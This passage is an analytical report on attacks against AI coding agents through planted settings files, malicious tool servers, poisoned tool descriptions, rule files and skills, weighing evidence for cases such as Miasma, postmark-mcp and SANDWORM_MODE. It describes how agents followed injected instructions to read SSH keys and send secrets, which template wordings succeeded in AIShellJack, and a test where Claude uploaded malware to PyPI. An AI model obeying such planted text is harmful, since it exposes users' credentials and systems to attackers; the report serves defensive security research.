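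Tenable reports that the Miasma worm also searched the developer's home folder for the settings files of known agents, so it could add session-start commands to them. Settings in the home folder can apply to every project on the machine, so a team that removed the planted files from its repository could still have had the attacker's command on its developers' computers.

Fogel reports that the campaign reached 73 Microsoft repositories in June, but that figure doesn't show how many developers opened them in one of the four tools. The worm's spread doesn't prove that the agent settings ran the program either, because Miasma was also stealing credentials through npm packages. The campaign caused confirmed harm, since it used stolen accounts to change real projects. But neither Fogel nor SafeDep identifies a victim whose machine ran the program because of the agent settings, so the evidence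 firmly establishes only that the settings were planted in the wild.

### The Amazon Q flaw

CVE-2026-12957 is the identifier for a publicly disclosed security flaw. No attack is known to have used the flaw, and it is unrelated to the 2025 wiper prompt.

Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* reports that when a developer opened a project in VS Code, Amazon Q looked for a configuration file listing tool servers and started the ones it found. An attacker could publish a project whose configuration file gave a hostile command for starting a server. The command would run with access to the developer's environment, including any cloud credentials and access keys. As with Miasma's settings, no model had to read or approve anything.

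An attacker's possible next steps depended on the developer's access. The Hacker News (2026) mentions setting up lasting access to the cloud account, reaching internal services and moving on to the systems that serve customers.

Wiz wrote that the servers started without the user's consent, whereas AWS's bulletin of 23 June, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), says the flaw "requires the user to trust the workspace when prompted". The two statements concern different permissions. VS Code prompted the developer to trust the project, but Amazon Q did not request permission to start the servers listed there. Wiz's position is stronger, because a person who agrees to open some code for reading has not knowingly agreed to run a stranger's program.

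The flaw was in Language Servers for AWS, a component that Amazon Q's plugins share, so it affected users of JetBrains, Eclipse and Visual Studio as well as VS Code. AWS fixed it in version 1.65.0. Amazon Q now asks for approval before it starts any tool server, and it limits which environment variables a server can read, according to The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository could steal your AWS*. The limit on variables is more dependable because it can keep cloud keys in the environment from a malicious server even if the user approves it.

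The same audit found a second flaw, CVE-2026-12958. Amazon Q did not check for symbolic links, which are files that point to another location on the disk. A hostile project could use one to make the plugin write a file outside the project's folder.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) assessed the first flaw in June. Its entry, reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-12957 (GCVE-0-2026-12957)*, rates the technical impact as total and lists exploitation as "none", meaning that CISA knew of no attacks at the time. A successful attack might have left little trace, since the developer would have seen a project open normally.

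AWS could fix its flaw by adding a confirmation prompt that should have been there from the start. Claude Code and Gemini CLI ran the session-start commands in Miasma's launch files as their documentation describes, so the files exploited no comparable mistake in either tool.

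## Malicious tool servers on package registries

In the Downloads folder attack, the tool server was only a pretext for running a command. Other attackers have published tool servers, mostly on npm, for developers to install on purpose. The best-known of these, postmark-mcp, sent copies of its users' outgoing emails to a stranger in September 2025. It used one line of ordinary code and no hostile instructions to the model. SANDWORM_MODE, a worm disclosed in February 2026, installed a tool server that contained hostile instructions for the model, but no published evidence shows an agent following them.

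### Harm through code and harm through text

A tool server can harm its user through its code, like the currency converter that also stole access tokens, or through the text it gives the model in tool descriptions and replies. An attacker might use this text to tell the model to open a private file and put the contents in the tool's input, which goes to the server.

An attacker's best method depends on where the tool server runs. Many tool servers run on the developer's machine, where their code has the user's permissions and can open files without the model's help. Others run on their operator's computers, and the agent reaches them over the internet. A remote server receives only what the agent sends it, so an attacker who wants other data must get the model to send it.

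### One added line in postmark-mcp

Companies use Postmark to send emails such as receipts and password resets. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, had published a tool server on GitHub that let an agent send emails through the service and look up templates and delivery statistics. The company had not put the server on npm, but on 15 September 2025 an account called phanpak published a copy there under the project's name. The Hacker News reports that the same account maintained 31 other packages.

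According to Koi, the copy worked as advertised up to version 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added a line of code that put the publisher's address in the BCC field of outgoing emails.

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the source code of version 1.0.18, which shows where the line took effect:

1. The user asks the agent to email a customer.
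2. The model calls the sending tool and supplies a recipient, a subject and the text.
3. The server's code assembles the message and adds the blind copy.
4. Postmark delivers the email to the customer and the copy to the publisher, with any attachments.
5. The server returns a confirmation to the model that repeats the recipient and subject but leaves out the blind copy.

A user who checked the tool call before approving it would have seen only what the model supplied in step 2. The customer would not have seen the extra address either, because email programs don't show blind-copied addresses to other recipients.

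The server added the extra recipient's address after the model had called the tool, and would have done the same for any other program that called it. Nothing in the code was written to steer the model. The tool descriptions were plain labels such as "Recipient email address", and Snyk classes the attack as a code backdoor rather than a prompt-based attack. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* wrongly reports that the line "told agents" to copy the emails.

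Press accounts also overstate what the server could reach. It had no tool for reading a user's inbox, so it could copy only the emails that an agent sent through it. In version 1.0.18, only the ordinary sending tool contained the extra line, while the tool for sending emails from a template did not. Koi was concerned that the copied messages might include password-reset emails, but Infosecurity Magazine reported that the added command let the server reset passwords.

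### Koi's estimate of the emails exposed

Koi presents its estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day as a guess. It assumes that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads are in active use, which gives 300 organisations, and that each organisation sends 10 to 50 emails a day through the server.

Only the download figure is a measurement, and it probably overstates how many developers received the backdoor. Koi writes that developers downloaded the package 1,500 times "every single week", but the package was on npm for only about ten days. The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads, so the weekly figure is close to the total for the package's entire time on npm. Some of those downloads were made before 17 September, when the package had no backdoor. Security scanners and other automated systems probably account for many more, since phanpak published up to 19 versions in three days and each new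 version attracts automatic downloads.

Because the estimate multiplies several numbers together, an error in any of them carries straight through to the result:

| Change to Koi's assumptions | Organisations | Emails a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 3,000–15,000 |
| Two downloads per organisation instead of one | 150 | 1,500–7,500 |
| 5% of downloads in active use instead of 20% | 75 | 750–3,750 |
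| 1% of downloads in active use | 15 | 150–750 |
| 1 to 5 emails a day instead of 10 to 50 | 300 | 300–1,500 |
| Two downloads per organisation, 5% in use, 1 to 5 emails | About 38 | About 38–188 |

Koi calls the 20% estimate conservative but gives no reason, and it seems high for a package that was days old. The email rate is just as uncertain. An online shop normally sends receipts and password resets by calling Postmark directly, so those messages would not pass through a tool server. The high end is possible for a company that had set up an agent to answer customers all day, but a developer trying out the server might have sent only a few test messages.

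Some later reports changed Koi's numbers. Infosecurity Magazine starts from 15,000 users, but 20% of that would be 3,000 organisations, not the 300 it reports. *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* (Witts, 2025) gives 3,000 to 15,000 as the total number of emails exposed, but Koi meant the number per day. At that rate, the total would be 24,000 to 120,000 emails over the eight days between the malicious release and Koi's report of 25 September.

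Postmark may be able to give a more accurate count of the stolen emails than any of these estimates, because every copy went through its service with the publisher's address in the blind-copy field. Its public statement gives no number, and the published accounts don't name any organisation whose emails were stolen. Someone probably used the server for real messages, but on the public evidence the case belongs in the second grade (planted in the wild).

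### Conflicting accounts of the publisher

Postmark wrote that it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package or the malicious activity" and that its service remained secure. It told anyone who had used the package to remove it, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email. Postmark said a malicious actor had impersonated the company and built trust over 15 versions before adding the backdoor.

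Koi's article describes the case in two different ways. In one account, the publisher is a software engineer in Paris who used a real name, had a record of legitimate projects and then turned against the package's users. Koi speculates that the reason may have been money troubles or an offer from someone else. In the other account, the case is "classic impersonation", in which an attacker copied Postmark's code and added the malicious line.

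The dates suggest that an honest developer is unlikely to have turned malicious later. Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious, but Snyk dates the first version to 15 September, only two days before the backdoor. Even with 15 versions, two days is too short to establish much of a track record.

The choice of address fits less well with a planned theft. Its domain belonged to a shop for Paris-themed gifts, which Koi thinks was another of the publisher's side projects, and an attacker trying to stay hidden would be unlikely to use it. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) found that the GitHub profile connected to the account looked like a real developer's, and suggests that the attacker may have wanted one particular user's emails. Someone else could have taken over the phanpak account, which would explain the contrast,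 but none of these reports offers evidence for that.

The publisher did not reply to Koi or Infosecurity Magazine, and deleted the package after Koi made contact. Koi interprets the deletion as an attempt to destroy evidence, but the deletion also stopped new users from installing the backdoor, so it is weak evidence of motive.

The package caused some confusion by listing Jabal Torres, who works for Postmark, as its author. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Torres created the genuine project, so the name almost certainly came with the copied code. About a year later, Torres signed Postmark's article on the server's progress. By then the company was itself publishing the genuine server on npm, as @activecampaign/postmark-mcp.

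### Tool poisoning

Researchers had shown five months earlier that a tool server could steal emails using text alone. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for hostile instructions in a tool's description. Invariant Labs, which develops security software for agents, tested the idea on Cursor.

In their first experiment, the researchers built a tool that added two numbers. They wrote instructions in the tool's description for the model to read the user's private SSH key and the file where Cursor keeps its tool-server settings, which often contains credentials for other services. The model was then to pass both to the tool as an extra input and distract the user with an explanation of how addition works. Cursor's agent followed the instructions. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog hid most of the input, so a user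 could approve the call without seeing that it included a private key.

In the second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent emails and to another server that offered the adding tool. The tool's description now included a claim that all emails had to go to a different address for technical reasons. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, it used the trusted server but sent the message to the attacker. The attack worked without the user adding any numbers, because the model had already read the adding tool's description.

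The outcome resembles that of postmark-mcp, but the two attacks have different weak points. Invariant Labs' attack depended on the model following the poisoned description, and anyone who opened the details of the tool call could see the false address. The line in postmark-mcp worked every time, whatever the model did, and never appeared in a tool call. But an attacker could have served the poisoned description from a remote server, with no code on the victim's machine, and it could misuse a genuine email server that the attacker had not tampered with.

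Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, calls the weakness a "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing its legitimate access. In the second experiment, the call passed the email server's check because it came from a trusted agent.

Because a server can change its tool descriptions after approval, Invariant Labs recommends that agents store a fingerprint of each description and check it before use. This check would catch a rewritten description but not the postmark-mcp backdoor, which was in the code. Pinning the package version would have helped in both cases. Users who stayed on postmark-mcp 1.0.15 never received the backdoor.

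The Invariant Labs tests are a proof of concept. They show that tool poisoning worked on Cursor in early 2025, but not how reliably, because Invariant Labs does not name the models or give a success rate.

### The rogue server in SANDWORM_MODE

In February 2026 Socket reported an npm worm that was built to use a similar method on real developers' machines and may have done so. The worm, SANDWORM_MODE, is named after a flag in its code. Its operators published 19 packages under two names. Raj (2026) explains in *SANDWORM_MODE*, an analysis for the software security company Endor Labs, that the packages had names close to those of popular ones such as claude-code, to catch people who mistyped.

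According to CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026), the malware started when a program loaded the package. It collected npm tokens, cryptocurrency keys and any environment variables whose names suggested a secret, and sent the cryptocurrency keys out at once. On a developer's machine it then waited 48 to 96 hours before doing anything else. On a build system, which may exist for only a few minutes, it continued immediately.

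After the wait, the worm used stolen npm and GitHub credentials to spread into other packages and repositories. It also wrote a small tool server into a hidden folder, with a randomly chosen name that sounded like a developer utility. It then added the server to the settings of Claude Desktop, Cursor, VS Code and Windsurf, so that each would treat it as a tool server the user had chosen.

The server's text contained prompt injection, with instructions for the model to read SSH keys, AWS credentials, npm tokens and secrets from the environment without telling the user, and to pass them back through the tool. CrowdStrike calls this text the server's "system prompt" but does not specify whether it was in the tool descriptions or the server's general instructions.

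The worm had no obvious need for a model here. The rogue server ran on the victim's own machine, so its code could have opened the same files directly, and the worm had already used ordinary code to take npm tokens and environment secrets. The operators may have wanted the agent to read the files because security software treats that as normal behavior for an agent. The server could also have outlasted the infected package. A developer who deleted the package but didn't check the agent's settings would have kept a server that continued to request new credentials.

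### What CrowdStrike observed

CrowdStrike and Socket describe the same campaign. CrowdStrike credits Socket with the discovery, and its July 2026 report gives the same package count and publisher names. The report also analyzes how to detect the worm, but it is not evidence of a second outbreak.

Raj's analysis supports the claim that the malware installed the rogue server locally and registered it with assistants such as Cursor. Neither CrowdStrike's report nor the published summaries of Socket's findings describe an agent on a victim's machine reading the server's text and handing over a secret. CrowdStrike's staff ran a harmless imitation of the worm to demonstrate the company's detection software. The rogue server therefore belongs in the second grade, planted in the wild.

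Socket and CrowdStrike appear to disagree about whether the worm's routine for destroying the user's files was active. According to SecurityWeek, which draws on Socket's research, the worm contained code to wipe the home directory if it lost access to GitHub and npm, but the operators had left that code switched off. CrowdStrike writes that the routine "activates" if the worm can neither spread nor send data out. CrowdStrike may be describing what the code would do if switched on, in which case Socket's version is more precise.

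CrowdStrike investigated 14 of the worm's behaviours and found that only nine produced any signal its software could use. Only two of those were distinctive enough for alerts that customers would see. Detection was difficult because coding agents and build systems constantly do what the worm did, such as writing settings files, starting other programs and publishing packages. The waiting period made it harder still, because security software may have discarded its record of the installation by the time the worm became active.

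CrowdStrike suggests that security teams first record which tool servers and agent settings are normal on their networks. A new server entry in four programs at once would stand out against that record, but few organisations would have such a record yet.

### Later servers on npm

Almost all of the cases that followed postmark-mcp used code. Koi reported @lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server, a working tool that let agents run commands on the user's machine. It also contained two reverse shells, which are connections from the victim's machine that let an attacker type commands into it. One opened as soon as the package was installed. Koi counted hundreds of installs. The tool's advertised purpose was a good disguise, since anyone who saw unexpected commands could have attributed them to it.

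Choosing the genuine tool server does not protect users when an attacker has compromised it, although Semgrep said that taking the genuine server from GitHub would have avoided the postmark-mcp attack. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists three malicious versions of the official tool server from Postman, which makes tools for testing software interfaces and is unrelated to Postmark. A developer who checked the publisher's name would still have installed the malware. The record links to reports on the second wave of Shai-Hulud, an npm worm that hit many well-known packages in November 2025.

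Package names caused a different problem in June 2026. On npm, a company can reserve a prefix that only it can use, as ActiveCampaign has done, but names without a prefix go to whoever registers them first. The official server for step-by-step reasoning has the prefix @modelcontextprotocol, and someone registered a similar name without it. Agents often start tool servers with npx, which downloads a package from npm and runs it, so a developer or agent that leaves out the prefix can run a stranger's code within seconds.

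OSV's *MAL-2026-5476* (2026) describes a malicious package, mcp-server-fetch, as using a name that coding agents commonly call. OSV's *MAL-2026-5485* (2026) and *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) cover two more, named after the database products Supabase and Postgres. OSV's *MAL-2026-5477* (2026) covers an imitation of the server for Figma, a design program.

These packages may have been an experiment to measure how often people and agents request their names. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-5484* (2026), the imitation of the reasoning server sent out the computer's name, the current folder and some software versions. The Figma imitation sent similar details to the same kind of address, whose name includes the words "canary log". A canary is a harmless marker that sends an alert when somebody accesses it. The packages still ran code on strangers' machines without permission, and a thief could have used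 the same names to steal credentials.

OSV's *MAL-2026-11472* (2026) describes a clearer case from the end of July. The package mcp-server-boilerplate was named like a template for building tool servers, but its code collected the email addresses of anyone who installed it, partly by querying GitHub's command-line tool.

The closest case on PyPI involved packages for MemOS, which gives agents a long-term memory, rather than a tool server. Zanki (2026) reported in September, in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, that attackers had altered MemOS packages on both npm and PyPI to install programs that stole developers' secrets.

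### Fake cryptocurrency servers on GitHub

The newest case involved servers hosted on GitHub rather than a package registry. On 26 November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported two tool servers advertised as letting Claude, Cursor or Cline look up a user's points on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster (summarised in ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You the Moment Your AI Agent*, 2026). The user copied the project and added the server to the agent's settings, as the project's instructions recommended. When the agent started the server, the server's code began installing two pieces of malware in the background. In Apiiro's test on Windows, it fetched the payload about 18 seconds after launch.

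One of the two programs stole data. The other was a clipboard hijacker, which replaces cryptocurrency addresses the user copies with the attacker's. Permission prompts for tool calls gave no protection because the malware started before the model called any tool.

Apiiro traced about $49,900 in payments since February to the hijacker's 23 wallets. That is the clearest sign of money lost in any of these cases, but it doesn't measure the losses from the tool servers. The same operation had 36 live repositories on GitHub, so some or all of the victims may have got the hijacker from a different repository.

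## How often planted instructions work and how common they are

The documented cases are the ones somebody caught, so they can't show how many files and tools contain planted instructions or how often agents follow them. Controlled tests have measured how often particular agents obey them, and surveys of whole marketplaces give a rough idea of how common malicious add-ons are.

### AIShellJack

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested poisoned rule files on Cursor and GitHub Copilot with their automated system, AIShellJack. They took 314 attacks, covering 70 techniques, from a public collection of commands that security teams use to imitate intruders. The attacks included searching for passwords, adding user accounts and switching off security services.

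The researchers rewrote each attack description in neutral technical language. For example, one original described an adversary compressing data before stealing it, while the rewritten version asked only for the user's folder to be compressed into an archive. The researchers then put each description into a fixed template that presented the task as a compulsory first step for debugging, and inserted the template into a popular rule file.

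For each test, the system opened an open-source project containing the poisoned file, prompted the agent to tidy up the code according to the rules, and recorded the commands the agent ran in the next three minutes. Automatic approval was on, so no permission prompts appeared. An attack counted as a success if the agent ran a command that at least partly matched the intended one.

These are the results for all 314 attacks on the same TypeScript project:

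| Agent and model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cursor, choosing the model itself | 83.4% |
| Cursor with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot with Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

When Cursor chose the model, attacks succeeded between 66.9% and 84.1% of the time across five projects. The top of that range is the paper's headline figure of 84%. Two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that the automatic scoring was almost always right, but only 89.6% of the successful attacks had run in full. If that share held for every set-up, the rate of complete attacks would range from roughly 37% to 75%.

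Gemini 2.5 Pro was far easier to attack in Cursor than in Copilot, so the harness made a large difference. In 44.9% of the Copilot runs with Gemini, the agent used only ordinary development commands. The researchers had no access to its reasoning, so it may have recognised the attack and refused it, or overlooked it.

The wording of the template mattered even more. In a smaller test on Cursor with 20 of the attacks, the full template worked 15 times. With the heading that made the task compulsory but without the debugging excuse, it worked 17 times. With the excuse but without the heading, it never worked, and a version with minimal framing worked once. The agent apparently responded to the order rather than the reason given for it. Changing the developer's own request made little difference.

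The 41% to 84% range therefore describes how well one template worked on 2025 agents, not an average for everything an attacker might write. The near-zero results aren't very reassuring, because an attacker can choose the wording that works. McCarty's tests of the four Nx prompts also showed large differences between wordings.

Many of the 314 attacks were also mild. Listing the computer's environment variables counted as a success, although no data left the machine. Only nine attacks were meant to send data out, and they succeeded in 55.6% of tests, compared with 91.1% for attacks that only gathered information about the system.

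Users approve nearly all permission prompts, so the automatic approval is a smaller limitation than it may seem. The researchers also tested a version that told the agent to put the command into one of the project's program files and run the file. In 277 of 314 tests, the file contained the kind of command requested. A developer who later ran the program would also run that command, without any prompt from the agent.

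### Tests of newer agents

AIShellJack's results are old by the standards of coding agents. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes the same 314 attacks on the same generation of models, so it adds little about current agents.

Tests of 2026 agents are narrower. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a proof of concept that made Claude Code, with models up to Opus 4.8, and Codex, with GPT-5.5, run an attacker's code. The researchers spread instructions through a library's source code and had the agent check the library for security problems. Both agents were in modes that review actions automatically, so the attack got past a safeguard that was absent from the AIShellJack tests. The proof of concept doesn't measure how often the attack would work.

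Forever Security's success rates, more than 90% for Codex and about half for Claude Code, are each for a single attack. Comparing them with AIShellJack's rates can't show whether agents have become safer, because the instructions, permissions and definitions of success differ.

### What surveys of tool servers count

Surveys of how common the danger is use three words that are easy to confuse:

- **Vulnerable** software contains a mistake that somebody else could exploit. A tool server that pastes a user's text into a shell command is vulnerable even if its author is honest.
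- **Suspicious** software does something that attackers also do. A skill that reads an access token and sends it over the internet might be stealing it, or might be logging in to the service the token is for.
- **Malicious** software is meant to harm its user. Showing this takes evidence of what the software does and that its author intended it.

The large surveys of tool servers mostly measure vulnerability. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) began with 119 search results from the public catalogue of software flaws and kept only 24, partly because "MCP" has other meanings. Most of the 24 flaws were rated high or critical, but a severity rating measures what an attacker could do with a flaw, not whether anyone has used it.

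*Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed about 640 servers running on the internet in July 2026 and tested 414 of them for weaknesses. Of 464 servers confirmed in one search, 193 were missing from the next, within three days. An outside scan in May had estimated more than 21,000 MCP-related addresses, so the 414 may not be typical of the rest. Many servers run only on developers' own machines and would not appear in either count.

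*MCP-in-SoS* (2026) examines the code of open-source servers for similar weaknesses. Such studies help developers fix accidental flaws, but they can't show how many servers are malicious. The postmark-mcp backdoor might have passed such an audit, because its extra line worked as its author intended.

### Malicious skills

Research on skills, which are folders of instructions and sometimes scripts, comes closer to an answer because several teams have tried to determine which ones are actually malicious.

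*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) collected 31,132 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and found potentially risky patterns in 26.1% of them. Snyk's *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) analysed 3,984 skills, found at least one critical security issue in 13.4%, and confirmed 76 malicious payloads.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026 and narrowed them down in three steps:

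1. A program searched the scripts and instructions for 14 patterns associated with attacks, and a language model also read the instructions. This flagged 4,287 skills.
2. The researchers ran every flagged skill in a sealed container, with fake credentials as bait, for up to 60 seconds at a time. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address.
3. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 and agreed that 157 were malicious. Most of the others were harmless tools with a security purpose, such as password managers.

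The confirmed cases included a calculator that gave an attacker remote control of the computer and an email skill that secretly copied every message to a stranger, much as postmark-mcp did.

| Survey | What it counted | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | Potentially risky patterns | 26.1% |
| Snyk's report | A critical security issue | 13.4% |
| Snyk's report | Confirmed malicious payloads | About 1.9%, if each was in a different skill |
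| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Patterns associated with attacks | 4.4% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Suspicious behaviour when run | 0.8% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Confirmed malicious | 0.16% |

Even the two confirmed shares differ by a factor of about twelve. One likely reason is that Snyk found malicious skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, during a large attack there. A few busy publishers can change these percentages a great deal within days. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that investigators had linked at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub to twelve accounts by 5 February, and that one account had published 677 of them. To publish a skill, an attacker needed only a text file and an account more than a week old. The other survey did not cover ClawHub, but a single attacker was behind 54.1% of its confirmed cases.

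The 0.16% figure is a lower bound. Liu, Chen and colleagues rechecked 413 of the flagged skills they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, the unconfirmed skills would include about 80 more attacks, raising the share to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired during the test. If one in ten such skills concealed an attack, the total would more than triple. The researchers also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

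The researchers present the registries' removal of all 157 skills as independent confirmation of their findings. That is weak support, because a registry has little reason to keep a skill that researchers have reported as malware.

In this sample, 84.2% of the problems were in the skills' instruction files rather than their scripts. These are not necessarily all prompt injection, since an instruction file can also contain an ordinary command to download and run a program. Only 24 of the 157 skills contained attempts to override the agent's safety rules or the user's instructions. Milder attempts to steer the agent, such as telling it to suppress a warning, were much more common. All 157 belong in the second grade of evidence, planted in the wild, because the researchers observed them running only in their own containers.

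Each study's method leaves something out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* excluded 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared, some of which may have disappeared because they were malicious. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), people confirmed malicious skills by reading the instructions without running anything, which can expose a hostile instruction but not what a downloaded program will do. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), which covers 6,309 listings scanned in July and August 2026, deliberately excludes both the most popular skills and those that hardly anyone installs. Its percentages therefore describe moderately popular skills, and one publisher supplied 266 of the listings.

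### How false alarms outnumber real attacks

Marketplaces now scan the skills they list, with very different results. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that 46.8% of skills are flagged as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The paper notes that shares this high mean either many malicious skills or many false alarms. Most of the flagged skills are probably false alarms.

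Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills, 160 of them malicious, which is about the rate that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. Its scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

- The scanner flags 152 of the 160 malicious skills.
- It also flags 5% of the 99,840 harmless skills, which is 4,992.
- Of the 5,144 flagged skills, only 152 (3%) are malicious.

A skill flagged by this scanner has a 3% chance of being malicious, not the 95% a user might assume. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise that chance to only 13%. For half of the flagged skills to be malicious, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about 0.15% of harmless ones.

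In the real survey, 3.7% of the flagged skills were confirmed as malicious, which is close to the figure in this example. The number of warnings is therefore a poor estimate of the number of attacks. It still makes sense to check flagged skills first, because a flagged skill in the example is about eighteen times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random.

### Agents that installed unowned packages

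A field test in August 2026 used mistakes in companies' own documentation to get a limited view of what agents do inside companies, which surveys of marketplaces can't show.

Many websites now have a file called llms.txt, which summarises the site for AI models and often includes commands for installing the company's software. If a command names a package that nobody has registered, anyone can register the name, and whoever then runs the command will install that person's code. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists possible reasons for the unregistered names, including renamed or abandoned packages, copying errors and documentation that a model made up.

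The researchers, including Alon Hertz, worked for an Israeli startup. *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, from Tom's Hardware, identifies it as Pandex. The fullest account is *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* ("Supply-chain risk in llms.txt files for AI agents") by 三村 (2026). The team started with about 15,000 companies, found 6,214 working domains, and identified more than 237 package names and web addresses that a stranger could claim.

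Other reports give different counts. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes Ars Technica's figure of 120 files with unclaimed names, each on a different site. Both figures can be right, because one file can contain several such names. The total number of files is 8,265 in some reports and 8,565 in others, which looks like a typo.

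The team registered a handful of the names and published packages that did nothing except report that they had run. The first report arrived within four minutes from what Hertz identified as a Fortune 500 company, and a report from another such company followed within the hour. A few dozen companies eventually ran the packages.

Hertz's packages recorded the chain of programs that led to each installation, and these records showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. An installation alone would not have shown this, because automatic scanners download packages too. Sophos' *when ai doesnt know the target is real* describes a test in which Claude registered an unclaimed package name on the real PyPI and uploaded malware under it. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded the package, including a security company's automatic scanner.

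In a separate lab test with five model set-ups, some agents given only a vendor's name found the documentation themselves and installed an unclaimed package.

This is strong evidence that agents on company networks install packages without checking who owns them. It is weaker evidence about planted instructions, because there were none. The commands came from the vendors' own documentation, so an agent had no obvious reason to refuse them, and a human developer might well have copied them too.

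The figure of "a few dozen" also doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the files and installed nothing. Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* found that 97% of llms.txt files were never read, although the documentation of a popular software company presumably gets more visits than most. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* found instructions to the reading model in a small share of more than 500,000 files, but such instructions can be harmless.

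Hertz's team found that someone had already used the same method with malicious code. The documentation of Clerk, a service that handles user logins, contained a command whose name nobody had reserved on npm until a third party registered it and published a package that sent out information about any computer that installed it. Clerk has since corrected the documentation to specify its own package. The malicious package would have worked equally well on a person who typed the command, so it doesn't show that whoever registered the name was targeting coding agents.

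## What the cases show about the attack surface

A program's attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can try to get in. Unlike lab tests, the documented cases show which of those places attackers chose. The table covers eleven cases in which someone planted code or text outside a research test. In the last column, "planted" means the code or text was put in place in the wild, "run" means it ran on a victim's machine, and "harm" means harm was confirmed.

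| Case | Channel | Who could write to it | Kind of attack | Check that failed or held | Time online | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Extension | Holder of a stolen build token | Code that starts an agent | AWS's release process let it through | About 31.5 hours | Run, probably |
| Nx, August 2025 | npm package | Holder of a stolen npm token | Ordinary malware that also starts an agent | npm accepted the token | Just over 4 hours (main package) | Harm |
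| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Tool server | Its publisher | Ordinary malware | Postmark had not published on npm, so a copy could take the name | About 8 days | Planted |
| SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026 | Tool server | Malware already on the machine | Text for the model, plus ordinary malware | Agents' settings accepted the new server | Not known | Planted |
| Trivy, February 2026 | Extension | Probably the holder of stolen publishing credentials | Code that starts agents | Open VSX accepted the upload | Until 28 February | Planted |
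| hackerbot-claw, February 2026 | Rule file | Any GitHub user | Text for the model | Claude refused | Caught in 82 seconds | Planted |
| TrapDoor, May 2026 | Rule files | Malicious packages, or any GitHub user | Hidden text for the model, plus ordinary malware | GitHub flagged the hidden text in pull requests | Not known | Planted |
| Miasma, June 2026 | Settings and rule files | Holder of a stolen GitHub token | Commands that a program runs, plus one text for the model | Often no review; earlier trust in the folder still applied | Not known | Planted (harm elsewhere in the campaign) |
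| Downloads folder, October 2026 | Rule file | Not known | Text for the model | The agent obeyed; monitoring software stopped it | Not known | Run |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | Extension | Holder of a stolen marketplace credential | Ordinary malware | No comparison with the copy on Open VSX | About 11 hours | Run, probably |
| Cryptocurrency servers, November 2026 | Tool servers | Their publisher | Ordinary malware | No review before publication on GitHub | Not known | Planted (harm elsewhere in the operation) |

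JFrog's 42 repositories are missing from the table because too little is known about them to fill in a row.

In nine of the eleven cases, the attacker either used a stolen credential or got a developer to install something. A valid credential gets past most checks because registries and marketplaces mainly verify that an account has the right to publish. The failure can also be limited to one marketplace. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports Microsoft's statement that neither its marketplace nor npm carried the malicious copy of Claude Code. Developers who installed the same version under the same name from Microsoft's marketplace were safe.

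Five of the cases included text meant for a model to read, but only in the Downloads case is there evidence that a victim's agent acted on it. Where harm is confirmed, ordinary code did most or all of the damage. This difference may partly reflect what is easy to detect. Stolen secrets in public repositories and payments to a thief's wallet leave public traces, while the record of an agent following a rule file is on the user's disk.

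An attacker who gets into one channel can often write to another. TrapDoor's packages wrote rule files, and SANDWORM_MODE's packages added a tool server to the settings of four programs. The Downloads attack went in the opposite direction, from a rule file to a tool server entry to an npm package.

### Familiar supply-chain attacks with a new target

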